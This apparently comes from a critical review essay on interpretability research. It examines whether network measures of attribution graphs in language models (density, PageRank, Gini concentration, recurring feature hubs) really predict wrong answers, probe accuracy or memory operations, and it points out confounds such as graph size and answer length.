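| Density | Higher |
| Share of node triples with no edges | Lower |
| Share of node triples in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
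| Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better connected graphs, while wrong answers depend too heavily on a few dominant nodes. They report the same pattern in Qwen3 8B.

The six measures are less independent than they look because several of them change with edge density. In a forward-only graph with randomly placed edges, if 10% of the possible edges exist, about 73% of node triples have no edges and 0.9% have two unconnected nodes pointing to a third. If 20% exist, the shares are about 51% and 3.2%. Average degree and the length of the longest path also rise with density, so a difference in density alone could produce the differences in the first five rows of the table.

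The result in the sixth row could be due to graph size. PageRank scores sum to 1, so the average score is 0.01 in a graph with 100 nodes and 0.005 in one with 200. The highest score will often be lower in the larger graph even if neither graph has a hub. The node with the highest score may also be the output, as in the six-node drawing.

Answer length is an obvious alternative explanation, because a longer answer has more tokens and so allows longer paths. In both of the paper's worked examples, the wrong answer is shorter than the corrected one because the model stops before finishing its reasoning. Guo and colleagues report no control for answer length or graph size, and they give no pruning threshold.

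The meaning of "deeper" is also unclear. The formal definition gives each token a separate node in every layer, but the construction procedure merges these into one node per token. If the nodes are merged, a long path passes through many tokens but not necessarily many layers. A separate measurement is more relevant to depth. Correct answers had a larger share of their activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while wrong answers had a larger share in the early layers.

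Guo and colleagues then trained a graph neural network to detect wrong answers, using half the graphs for training and validation and half for testing. On average, it improved accuracy by 11.53% over asking the model that gave the answer whether it was correct. This detector can also use length. It receives each node's type, such as question, context or answer, and sums information over all nodes, so it could learn to count the tokens in the answer. A classifier that sees only the lengths of the question, documents and answer would be a better baseline.

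Guo and colleagues found that, when the documents mixed useful and distracting passages, the question's tokens influenced one another more when the model answered correctly, especially in the first eight layers. They therefore changed the model's attention weights while it was answering. In early layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the generated text.

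Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports the idea that the model attended too little to the question. But the researchers had used the same 667 questions to find the pattern, and they report no comparison with other ways of rescaling attention. The experiment also doesn't test any of the six network measures, because they didn't alter a hub or check whether the graphs became denser.

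### Predicting how well a probe works

Palit and colleagues also measured the structure of graphs traced back from linear probes. For each concept and layer in Gemma 2 2B, they averaged 35 measures over 100 prompts, so about 10,400 graphs gave only about 104 data points. They then tried to predict from these averages how accurately each probe recognises its concept.

The best predictor's ranking of the data points had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the real ranking, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. The baseline did badly partly because some concepts are easier to recognise than others at any depth. After the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the correlation was 0.59 for depth alone and 0.93 for the graph measures.

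The graph measures may still be an indirect way of identifying the concept and layer. A graph traced from layer 5 can't contain features from later layers, so its size and path lengths depend on where it starts. The cross-validation held out each data point when predicting it, but the training set could still include neighbouring layers for the same concept. Graphs of adjacent layers have a Jaccard index of about 0.9 from the early middle layers onwards. A predictor could therefore learn to identify roughly which concept and layer a graph came from, then predict the accuracy of the adjacent layers. No baseline predicted each probe's accuracy from its neighbours without using a graph.

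Testing a predictor on a concept left out of its training is harder. In Gemma, this gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correlations for unseen concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, and the within-concept correlation was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. Llama did better in one test, where a predictor trained on the first eight layers reached 0.90 on the last eight. But the predictor's main signal was the number of token embeddings in the graph, which gives little information about how features connect.

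The ablation experiment gives more direct evidence about the model. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph that explained the probe's score (the concept graph) and another that explained the next token (the output graph). They then removed the features found only in the concept graph, only in the output graph, or in both. Each cell shows the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts on which the model's next token changed.

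| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Only in concept graph | 41.3, 0% | −12.1, 0% | −16.4, 0% | 29.8, 25% |
| Only in output graph | 101.8, 100% | 28.7, 100% | −20.9, 92% | 41.8, 100% |
| In both | 36.5, 38% | 0.6, 30% | −11.2, 17% | 2.9, 67% |

Removing the concept features changed the probe's score and usually left the next token alone. Removing the output features did the opposite.

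However, the experimental setup guaranteed part of this separation. The toxicity probe reads from layer 22 and the truthfulness probe from layer 14, but the output graph can also contain features from later layers. Removing those features can change the next token but can't affect a probe at an earlier layer. Features found only in the concept graph had been pruned from the output graph, so most of them should have little effect on the output. The researchers don't report removing random features for comparison.

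The shared features are more relevant to a search for hubs because they contribute to two different targets. For toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness, removing them changed the probe's score more than removing the features found only in the concept graph. But there were about 165 to 195 shared features per prompt, and Palit and colleagues didn't measure whether a few of them caused most of the change or how they were connected.

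### Is concentrated influence a good sign?

Guo and colleagues associate concentration with wrong answers, but Palit and colleagues associate it with layers where the probe works well. Palit and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every node has the same influence and approaches 1 when a single node has nearly all of it. In their study, layers where the probe was more accurate also had higher density and stronger individual edges.

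| | Retrieval study | Concept study |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Token | Feature at one token position |
| Target of the graph | Model's answer | Linear probe's score |
| Pruning | Not reported | 80% of node influence, 95% of edge influence |
| Measure of concentration | Highest PageRank | Gini coefficient of influence |
| What the study compares | Correct and wrong answers | Layers with more and less accurate probes |
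| Concentration goes with | Failure | Success |

The two results could both be true, even of the same graph, because merging features into tokens can turn a concentrated graph into an evenly spread one. Suppose an answer depends on four tokens, each with 25% of the influence. If each token has ten active features, one with 20.5% of the total influence and nine with 0.5% each, then four of the 40 features have 82% of the influence.

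"Success" also means different things in the two studies. A probe can accurately detect toxicity in a layer whether or not the model then gives a good answer.

Neither result is very secure by itself. Graph size could explain the retrieval finding. The concept finding holds for toxicity and sentiment in Gemma, but the difference in Gini coefficient wasn't statistically significant for reasoning or truthfulness. For reasoning in Llama, density and the strongest edge to the output were *lower* in the more accurate layers. The Gini coefficient also rises when a graph gains many nodes with little influence, which could happen because graphs from later layers have more features to include.

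Evidence from graphs of attention weights is closer to the retrieval result. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) links false or unsupported answers to information bottlenecks in three families of models. But the measures that reveal the bottlenecks differ between families, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same graphs, once with features as nodes and once with tokens as nodes, and match the graphs on size. Until someone does this, there is little reason to treat concentration as good or bad in general.

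### Has anyone found a stable hub?

A graph measure can predict errors even if there is no stable hub. Zhao and colleagues record the mean and maximum centrality in each graph, but not which feature has the maximum. Ten graphs could all have a maximum degree of 30, with a different feature reaching it in each. Guo and colleagues likewise record the highest PageRank, but not whether the same kind of node has it each time. Neither study set out to find a stable hub or core, or compared its graphs with a null model.

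Nobody appears to have published a *k*-core or rich-club analysis of language-model attribution graphs. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the neurons with the highest degree tend to recur across inputs, but its edges are correlations between neurons rather than causal effects. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) divides attribution graphs into clusters to speed up the search for circuits. It uses spectral clustering, which will divide almost any graph, so the clusters alone aren't evidence of modules.

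Mao and colleagues' study of how models handle stored facts about a user is the closest to a hub study. They examined three operations: extracting facts from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to add, change or delete a stored fact (Manage), and answering a question from stored facts (Read). For each operation, they built 200 graphs in each of four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models, then counted the influential features that recurred.

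In Qwen3 8B, Write and Read shared a cluster of about ten recurring features around layer 34, which the researchers call a hub. They found similar clusters in the Qwen3 4B and 14B models and in Gemma 3 4B, but none in the smallest model of either family. The 8B hub appeared in 45 of 60 held-out Write graphs. The hub's most frequent feature was also among the top five for all three operations in a second memory system with different prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one set of instructions.

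The hub has a causal effect in at least one model. Removing it from Qwen3 8B during Read lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from the same layer. Copying the hub's activations from one Read prompt into an unrelated one changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers never did. The model never switched to the answer from the first prompt, so the hub doesn't seem to store the fact itself. Mao and colleagues think it carries information about how the answer should depend on the context. Copying the hub's activations changed no predictions in the 4B model and 10 of 200 in the 14B model.

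This is good evidence that Qwen3 8B has a recurring group of features that matters. It is weaker evidence for a hub in the network sense, because the researchers identified the group by how often its features recur, not by degree or centrality. The overlap figures also don't distinguish models with a hub from models without one. Write and Read share 6 of their top 30 features in the 8B model and 7 in the 0.6B model, which has no hub.

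A shared template could explain some of the recurrence, since every prompt for a given operation ends with the same opening of a data record. But it can't explain all of it, because Manage prompts in the first memory system also end this way and their graphs don't include the hub's main feature.

The hub's position in layer 34, the second-to-last layer of Qwen3 8B, also limits what it could do. Its features can affect only the features in the last layer and the output. They could gather information from much of the network, but they could not broadcast it widely within the same forward pass.
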